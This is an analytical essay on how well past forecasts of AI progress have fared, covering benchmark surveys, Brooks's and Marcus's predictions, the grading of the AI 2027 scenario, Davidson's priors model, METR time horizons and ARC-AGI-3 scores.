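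On the Olympiad question, the experts gave an 8.6% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are about 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. However, the four failures are correlated, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong.

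Experts were still too cautious several years later. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its panel had expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. The best system scored 33%.

A single wrong assumption can produce errors of this size. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a much more elaborate version of Moravec's calculation to estimate when AI would have enough computing power to transform the world. A reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, who says Cotra came close on the price of computing power and on how much companies would spend. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the first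 rate multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and the second by 243. Her 30% figure came mainly from research on an old image-recognition task for which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

### One year, 421 forecasters

The errors were smaller in a survey at the end of 2024, which asked 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

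| Question about the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
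| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some who underestimated scores on Cybench had expected companies to avoid reporting high ones, because these might suggest a model was good at cyberattacks.

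Forecasters expected too much on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and faults in some of its 500 problems may explain the miss. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%, because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system might not have been able to reach the forecast 88% legitimately.

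The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey had given forecasters an outdated figure for OpenAI. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

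Forecasters in the survey also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove that the forecasters lacked skill, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what the models could do.

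These forecasters were not typical. Most had found the survey through its organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them sooner, so the group's success doesn't suggest that people with short timelines understand the technology better.

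### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks published dated predictions of his own on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a "no earlier than" year. For some he also gave a latest date, and for others he predicted only that something would not happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050. In mid-2026 he declared seven predictions correct ahead of their due dates, which ranged from 2026 to 2028. That left 19 open. The table shows a selection.

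| Prediction | Date | State by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Ten cities planned for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi in a major US city that goes from any address to any other | Not before 2032 | Waymo comes close in San Francisco, with remote help |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
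| A robot carries parcels from a van into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A talking assistant with long-term context is in use | 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's view |
| People agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |

Brooks judges that his predictions held up well overall but were a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. He was certainly closer on robots than the companies that were promising household help within a few years. However, a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if it happens sooner. His prediction about electric cars will still be correct even if they never reach 30% of sales. Such predictions are useful for challenging other people's promises, but they don't show whether he knows when something will happen.

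Two of his verdicts also look generous. Brooks now accepts taxis with remote helpers for his prediction about 50 cities, since Waymo won't reach 50 cities in time even with their help. If he accepted them for his 2032 prediction too, that prediction would have nearly failed. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years early. He objects that people still assist the cars, and that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. The second objection is fair under his original wording, but the first judges his prediction by an easier standard than he used for the 50 cities.

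The other generous verdict is about language models. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing would cause great excitement in 2023, and said that someone was already working on it and that papers about it existed. He was right about all of this, though he admits that he had no idea it would be language models. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and he himself explains that language models are the same kind of network with many more layers. He had also expected popular articles announcing the end of the deep-learning era by 2020.

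### Marcus and the boldest optimists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of language models, has done best when betting against specific promises. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and Marcus publicly offered to bet $1 million that he was wrong. Musk didn't accept. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, calls Musk's claim "mostly false" but notes that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to evaluate. One forecaster in the collection gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, but none did.

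Marcus's own forecasts for single years have mostly been right. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no robust way to stop models making things up. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and models still make things up. For 2025 he predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for a user, would be unreliable except perhaps in narrow uses. AI 2027, which disagrees with him about almost everything else, also predicted unreliable agents that year, and its forecasters later judged that prediction broadly accurate.

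His broader claims have fared worse. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and within four months Minerva had raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 6.9% to 50.3%. A reader who took the essay as a forecast about benchmarks would have been badly misled. Marcus could reply that he was writing about reliability and understanding rather than test scores, but the essay set no date or test that could have proved him wrong. Many of the mistakes he publicised have also disappeared. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported that GPT-3, given a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, continued it with the drinker's death, but later models handle such stories easily.

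Marcus has since made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about which of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. These predictions are much easier to check than the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall. But some of the tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, need human judges, and judges with different views of AI may disagree about whether a book qualifies.

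### How to score a scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027. It describes, a few months at a time, how AI might develop until the end of 2027. In this scenario, AI takes over writing software at the leading company in early 2027, and by December it far surpasses people at everything.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

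For the new scenario, the authors estimated how fast the world was moving compared with their story. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In simplified form:

pace = time a change takes in the scenario ÷ time it takes in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October, about six months after publication. Its valuation therefore grew at about 0.33 times the predicted pace (2 ÷ 6). The authors' own figure was 0.44, probably because they used different start and end dates.

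They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The most dramatic part of the scenario begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which delays that part to December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to mid-2028.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. When the authors gave each category equal weight, the overall figure was between 58% and 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing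 power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figures because they regard computing power as a less important sign of progress than what the systems can do.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Revenue and valuations had continued to rise, but the project had also changed its method. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of the clearest cases of slow progress, along with predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping forecasts whose dates had passed made sense for measuring the current pace. But because the two estimates don't measure the same thing, the increase doesn't show by itself how much AI progress sped up.

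The story itself had become less accurate. Its authors called the section on early 2026, about automated coding, "very on-point", but the mid-2026 section "more of a miss". In that section, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power. The authors would probably have heard if this had happened. Their worst quantitative error was about how much the public cares about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

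### Marking one's own work

The forecasters may well be right that the poll was a poor measure, but people grading their own forecasts look harder for faults in a measure after it gives them a bad result. The forecasters also chose which sentences counted as predictions and estimated some of the outcomes themselves. To their credit, they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result, and their first grade of 65% was not flattering.

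The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. In the latest round, five of the ten verdicts were partial, and the report tells readers to treat these "with appropriate suspicion" because its own team does the grading.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% pace for AI 2027 came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, which have little direct connection with what AI can do in the real world. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, because the scenario's later events depend on that speedup. AI 2027's authors estimated that progress on this part was only 17% of the forecast pace.

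Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the figure was misleading. Since writing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they thought AI made research 1.30 times as fast at the start and expected 1.60 a year later, but it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The increase is 0.30, as they predicted. Measured from their original starting estimate of 1.30, though, it is only 0.05, or 17% of what they expected.

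The newsletter's writer accepted the correction, but the critic was still right about what matters most. The scenario's later events depend most on this speed-up, which nobody can observe directly, so the estimate of it is the least certain number in the grading. One reader of Second Thoughts added that AI 2027 is two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. Good grades for the period of steady progress are weak evidence that the leap will happen.

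The pace also doesn't measure the accuracy of every author's own forecast. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He expected a superhuman programmer in 2030, three years later than in the story.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The AI 2027 forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates. They moved them later during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Individual forecasts for 2026 were also proving too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, a forecaster's January estimate of the time horizon METR would measure that year looked too low.

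The well-known forecast for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, instead moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. The question's resolution criterion may explain why this happened while AI systems were doing better than most experts had expected. A single system has to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous sentences, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Companies have little reason to build or test a system for that combination, so the date can slip even while AI improves at the tasks people use it for.

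Metaculus has a separate, more demanding question about general AI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives the forecast on that question in February 2026 as a 50% chance by 2033, and in July the date was October 2032. That date hardly moved, while the date for the supposedly easier milestone moved later. Neither forecast has come true or failed yet, so these changes show how opinion has shifted but not how accurate the forecasts are.

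### Tests and the world outside them

In the table, "too fast" means that the forecaster expected more progress than there was by the date, and "too slow" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI makes training radiologists pointless | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Record number of training positions in 2025 | Too fast |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None from Tesla | Too fast |
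| Executives: 18 promises about driverless cars | By 2025 | None met, by Brooks's standard | Too fast |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| Steinhardt's contest: 12.7% on MATH | June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | 2025 | Gold-medal score | Too slow |
| Survey: 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
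| Survey: 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Survey: $16 billion in AI revenue | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Survey: 2% of Americans most concerned about technology | End of 2025 | 0.625% | Too fast |
| Brooks: no taxi between any two addresses | Before 2032 | Waymo comes close | Too slow, if remote help counts |
| AI 2027: events of 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the pace | Too fast |

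The benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated progress, while those for 2025 were closer, with some too high and others too low. Forecasts were far too optimistic about how quickly AI would be deployed in cars and hospitals. Revenue also depends on people using AI in the real world, but it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

A likely reason is that people can start using some products without changing much else. Anyone with a browser can subscribe to a chatbot on the day it comes out. A robotaxi company needs cars, permits, depots and remote staff in every new city. A hospital that buys software for reading scans still needs someone to do the rest of the radiologist's job.

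However, the table exaggerates the contrast. Hinton's remark and the carmakers' promises became famous because they failed, and the executives had products to sell. The contest organizers chose their questions in advance and reported every answer. The survey of 421 people is better evidence, since the same forecasters answered both kinds of question. They were fairly accurate about benchmarks, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

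## When is it reasonable to extrapolate from early success?

Even an impressive early success is evidence for a forecast only if approaches that reach the goal are more likely to produce it than approaches that don't.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a new method starts with a 10% chance of leading to human-level AI within 30 years. Suppose also that 60% of the methods that get there produce a striking demonstration early on, and that 30% of the methods that fail produce one too. Out of 100 such methods, 10 get there, and 6 of those have a demonstration to show. The other 90 fail, but 27 of them have one as well. The chance that a method with a demonstration gets there is therefore:

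6 ÷ (6 + 27) ≈ 18%

The ratio of 60% to 30%, called the likelihood ratio, is 2. The demonstration has raised the chance of success from 10% to 18%, but more than four in five methods with a striking demonstration still fail. The chance would stay at 10% if the ratio were 1 and rise to about 53% if it were 10.

Nobody knows the real numbers for AI, but the calculation is still useful because it shifts attention from how impressive a demonstration is to what else could have produced it. The good opening moves of Greenblatt's chess program, for example, could have come from a book. A demonstration is also weaker evidence when it can't reveal an obstacle. If the combinatorial explosion stops a program only on large problems, that program will do as well on small ones as a program that can handle both.

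Five independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 10% chance to 78%. But successes in AI often share a cause. The General Problem Solver used the same heuristics as the Logic Theorist, so anyone who had seen the Logic Theorist work could expect its successor to solve similar puzzles, whether or not the approach led any further.

### Does past overoptimism count against present optimists?

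Extrapolating from failed forecasts requires the same care. Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 and Good's forecast for 1978 both failed. They would have failed whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or in 2135, so we can't use their failure to judge which date is more likely.

Leading researchers were confident in the 1960s, when the goal was at least six decades away, so experts' confidence alone is poor evidence that the goal is close. This is a reason to give their confidence little weight and look at the other evidence, but not to expect the opposite of what they say.

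Muehlhauser examined the view that today's AI projections are probably too optimistic because the field has been prone to repeated hype. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If he is right, the record contains one large episode of overoptimism about human-level AI rather than one every decade, which is weak evidence that AI projections are usually too optimistic.

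By contrast, the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier, from 2049 to 2033, between 2021 and 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning about superhuman AI.

### Davidson's model of repeated failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how much decades of failure should lower the chance of developing AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about its chances if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded.

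Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for sunrises. Under this rule, if the sun has risen on all *N* days so far, the chance that it will rise tomorrow is (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). If each year of AGI research counts as a trial, the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project.

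Davidson therefore let the chance on the first trial, *p*, be much smaller. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is:

1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

His central estimate for *p* was 1 in 300. He counted 64 failed years, so the chance for the next year was 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or about 0.27%. The chance had started at 0.33%, so 64 years of failure lowered it by less than a fifth. The table shows the results for several values of *p*. The chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16 ÷ (1/*p* + 64 + 15).

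| Chance in the first year (*p*) | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance within 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.61% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 1% |

The sooner someone expected a project to succeed, the more its failure so far should change their forecast. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive by 2036. Anyone who put the chance much below 5% would be relying mainly on a belief that building AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

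The estimate depends mostly on *p*, which is also the hardest number to estimate. Davidson looked for comparable cases, including 11 major scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years, but he called all his arguments for particular values fairly weak. He also tried counting trials in researchers' working years or increases in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain many more trials, and his central estimate rose to 8% using researchers' working years and 15% using computing power. Combining the versions gave him about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

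The model leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding. Updated to the end of 2026, the calendar-year version counts 70 failures and gives a 1 in 370 chance of success in the next year. This is slightly lower than before, because the model counts the years that produced ChatGPT and its successors as six more failures. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider the missing evidence the most important, and he offered his result as a starting point for them to adjust.

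A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the model, called the model useless because AI research had no clear "first trial". The choice of starting date matters less than this suggests. If *p* is 1 in 100 and the count begins in 2000 instead of 1956, the chance by 2036 rises only from 9% to 12%. The reader also objected that nobody can give a sensible probability for that first trial, which is harder to answer.

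### Why successes look bigger than they are

Even someone who reasons correctly from a success can misjudge what the success was. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticised researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. Mitchell quotes his example of a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and so assumes what he should prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

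*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples. A program that stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind" may seem to know something about happiness. If the programmer renames "state of mind" as "G1073", the program works exactly as before, but "happiness is a G1073" looks much less impressive. The General Problem Solver would also have raised fewer hopes if its name had described what it did.

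McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and they are one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfidence about AI:

- **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** This is the first-step fallacy, as when commentators greeted Deep Blue's chess as the start of an AI revolution.
- **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in deep learning, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, now or soon. Mitchell objects that a second of unconscious perception can be extremely complex.
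- **Wishful mnemonics.** Researchers gave benchmarks names such as "reading comprehension". When programs beat people's scores on them, a headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although some programs had only found statistical shortcuts to the right answers.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Geoffrey Hinton noted that the brain has trillions of connections and that the largest networks had only billions, and was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell thinks this ignores the part that the body plays in thinking.

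In a talk in March 2021 she listed a fifth, the idea that intelligence can exist in a "pure" form, apart from any particular creature's goals and limits. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk.

Mitchell's fallacies are more useful for spotting bad arguments than for predicting what machines will do. Her 2021 paper listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. She was right that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, but it isn't reliable to assume that what is easy for people will be hard for machines, and vice versa, either.

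### Brooks's seven errors

Rodney Brooks made a longer list in 2017, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

| Error | What people do | Brooks's example |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating and underestimating | Expect too much soon and too little later | Satellite navigation |
| Imagining magic | Treat a future technology as having no limits | Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, might ask whether it could turn lead into gold |
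| Performance versus competence | Credit a machine with everything a person who did the same task could do | A program labels a photo of people playing Frisbee but has no idea whether a person can eat a Frisbee |
| Suitcase words | Use one word for many different abilities | "Learning" to use chopsticks and "learning" a tune |
| Exponentials | Assume that a quantity will keep doubling | The memory of an iPod |
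| Hollywood scenarios | Imagine one new machine in an otherwise unchanged world | A robot serves breakfast to a man with a printed newspaper |
| Speed of deployment | Forget how long old equipment stays in use | Factory computers that still run software from 1990 |

Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, states that people overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run effect. For example, the US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used the system for its intended purpose in 1991. The satellites now also time financial trades and help to keep the electricity grid running, uses their designers never imagined.

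Amara's law fits that history well, but it can't correct a particular forecast, because it doesn't specify how long the short run is. Brooks admits that an optimist and a pessimist can each read the law their own way. He gives more definite advice in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that people go wrong when they confuse this with the time a finished technology needs to spread.

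Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still considered four of the seven errors particularly relevant to the excitement about AI. But some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. Language models that accept images can answer his questions about Frisbees. He also wrote that machine learning needed a specially built system for each new kind of problem, but now one language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. People can still overrate a machine by judging it as they would a person, but the gap Brooks pointed to is narrower.

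### Muehlhauser's advice, and where it conflicts with theirs

Writing for MIRI in 2013, Muehlhauser was more favourable to extrapolation than Brooks or Mitchell. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected pundits' political predictions over many years and found that simply extending past trends was hard to beat. But Muehlhauser knew of no measure that could be used to forecast human-level AI this way. Progress on it would have to be regular enough to extrapolate, and reaching some level on it would have to strongly imply that human-level AI had arrived.

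Without one, he thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. He also passed on advice from forecasting research to give probabilities that someone can score, name events that would show which way things are going, compare one's forecast with the average of other people's forecasts, and break a large question into smaller ones.

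Muehlhauser distrusted forecasts that depend on particular discoveries. In the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought none would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The third proof came first, within a few years. Fermat's last theorem was not proved until the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

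Muehlhauser (2016) argued that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because people have a stronger incentive to achieve a capability than to achieve it in a particular way. Moravec's record fits this argument, since he correctly forecast cheap computing power but was wrong about software.

Brooks disagreed about trends in AI itself. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years to prepare, and saw no law governing how often such events would happen. Mitchell's objection goes further, because if narrow and general intelligence don't lie on one continuum, even a perfectly regular trend in narrow skills may never reach the goal of general intelligence. She wanted a better scientific understanding of intelligence before anyone claimed to know how far away the goal was, while Davidson thought he could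 estimate a rough probability without that understanding.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure progress across many tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR works out a system's time horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each task takes them.
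2. The AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to show how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it succeeds half the time.

A time horizon of one hour means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The system may need only a few minutes. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is shorter.

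| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. In that edition, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, using the 80% horizon, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

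The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, systems would reach a month in early 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in spring 2027 with four months, and in early 2028 with 196 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut recent values by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut delays the date by less than six weeks.

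METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system that succeeds on nearly every task gives METR too few failures to locate the task length at which it would succeed only half the time. In a hypothetical set with only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the measured success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The unreliable values show that METR needs longer tasks, not that progress has slowed or sped up.

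A trend like this is better evidence than a single success. A developer can choose which demonstration to show, but METR counts the failures too. A lucky result on one task has little effect on the curve. The trend also has a rate, so forecasters can use it to make predictions that can be proved wrong by a definite date. And the rise has continued since 2019 across many different systems, so it is hard to call it an isolated event.

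However, most of the tasks test related skills in writing and running software, so a hundred successes are much weaker evidence than a hundred successes on unrelated tasks would be. The tasks also have clear goals and results that a tester can check, unlike much of what people do at work. An employee who spends a month on a project may have to find out what the client wants, persuade a colleague and drop half the plan. If systems improve more slowly at such work, the trend will overstate their usefulness.

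### A test built to resist narrow skill

A designer can also try to raise the likelihood ratio by building a test that a narrow system is unlikely to pass. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 with this aim in March 2026. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by trying things. People can solve all the environments. Every environment has unfamiliar rules, and Brooks had observed in 2017 that a small change in the rules would defeat Deep Blue or AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go.

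The best system scored 0.5% at the release, according to the foundation's revised report. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three are verified scores on environments the foundation does not publish, so the systems could not simply have memorised the answers.

The foundation reported a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between the environment and the model. The foundation's standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing companies, produced the 62.7%. For the 99.9%, the harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. A September 2026 report in The Next Web also attributed the higher score to the harness rather than the model.

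When extrapolating from success at these games, it matters which part of the system was responsible, because software that helps a model through long games may not help it with other unfamiliar problems. This may not matter to a user who only wants the games solved.

Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems only repeat what they have seen. But it is weaker evidence of general ability than it would have been in March. Once a test is famous, companies have a reason to train their systems on similar games, so a system without general ability is more likely to score high. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

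### Are language models a path to general intelligence?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy magazine, September 2026). This is the most radical version of the first-step objection because, if it is right, scores could rise for years without bringing the goal any closer.

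It is also hard to test. The systems with the highest scores began as predictors of text, but their developers train them further by rewarding successful attempts, and give them tools and extra software. If one of them reached human-level AI, LeCun could say that these additions had made the difference, while a supporter of language models could say that language models had led to it.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that all existing AI systems, including language models, are built for a particular domain. In his account, a language model recombines text statistically and has no access to what the text means. If this account were complete, a high score on games with unfamiliar rules would be surprising. But part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Rehak describes general AI as having consciousness and emotions as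 well as abstract thought. A machine could do the full range of a person's intellectual work and still not meet that definition.

Bender (2026) objects that companies present many separate systems as one thing called "AI". Success at protein folding, chess and conversation then looks like the work of a single flexible learner, although engineers built a different system for each. This is a good reason not to count Deep Blue's chess and a chatbot's essays together as progress towards general intelligence. The objection applies less to METR's results, because there one system attempts the whole range of tasks.

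Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. The ARC Prize Foundation's caution partly supports him. But AI could be progressing rapidly towards AGI without having reached it, so his claim is much weaker than LeCun's.

The technologist Ramez Naam raises a different problem in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). If AI were speeding up its own development, he would expect to see the results, but he reads OpenAI's figures on real research tasks as flat. One reply is that a forecast based on METR's trend doesn't need an explosion, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year at a steady rate. This only partly answers him, because if scores on test tasks climb while results on real research stay level, the tests have stopped measuring what forecasters want to know.

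Rehak also notes that the milestones for general AI keep shifting, from beating the world chess champion to generating text. Supporters of language models think critics keep changing the standard. Critics answer that each success showed the task needed less general intelligence than people had thought, which was true of chess. But if critics give this answer after every success, no result could change their minds. They can avoid this by saying in advance which result would count as evidence, as Marcus did in his bet with Brundage.

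### When extrapolation has worked

Computer chess is the clearest case of successful extrapolation. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy, a chess master, asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one named the right year, 1997. Thirteen expected it between 1992 and 1995, 28 named a later year, and one answered "never". According to MIRI's article, people who simply extended the trend, including Ray Kurzweil, got the date almost exactly right.

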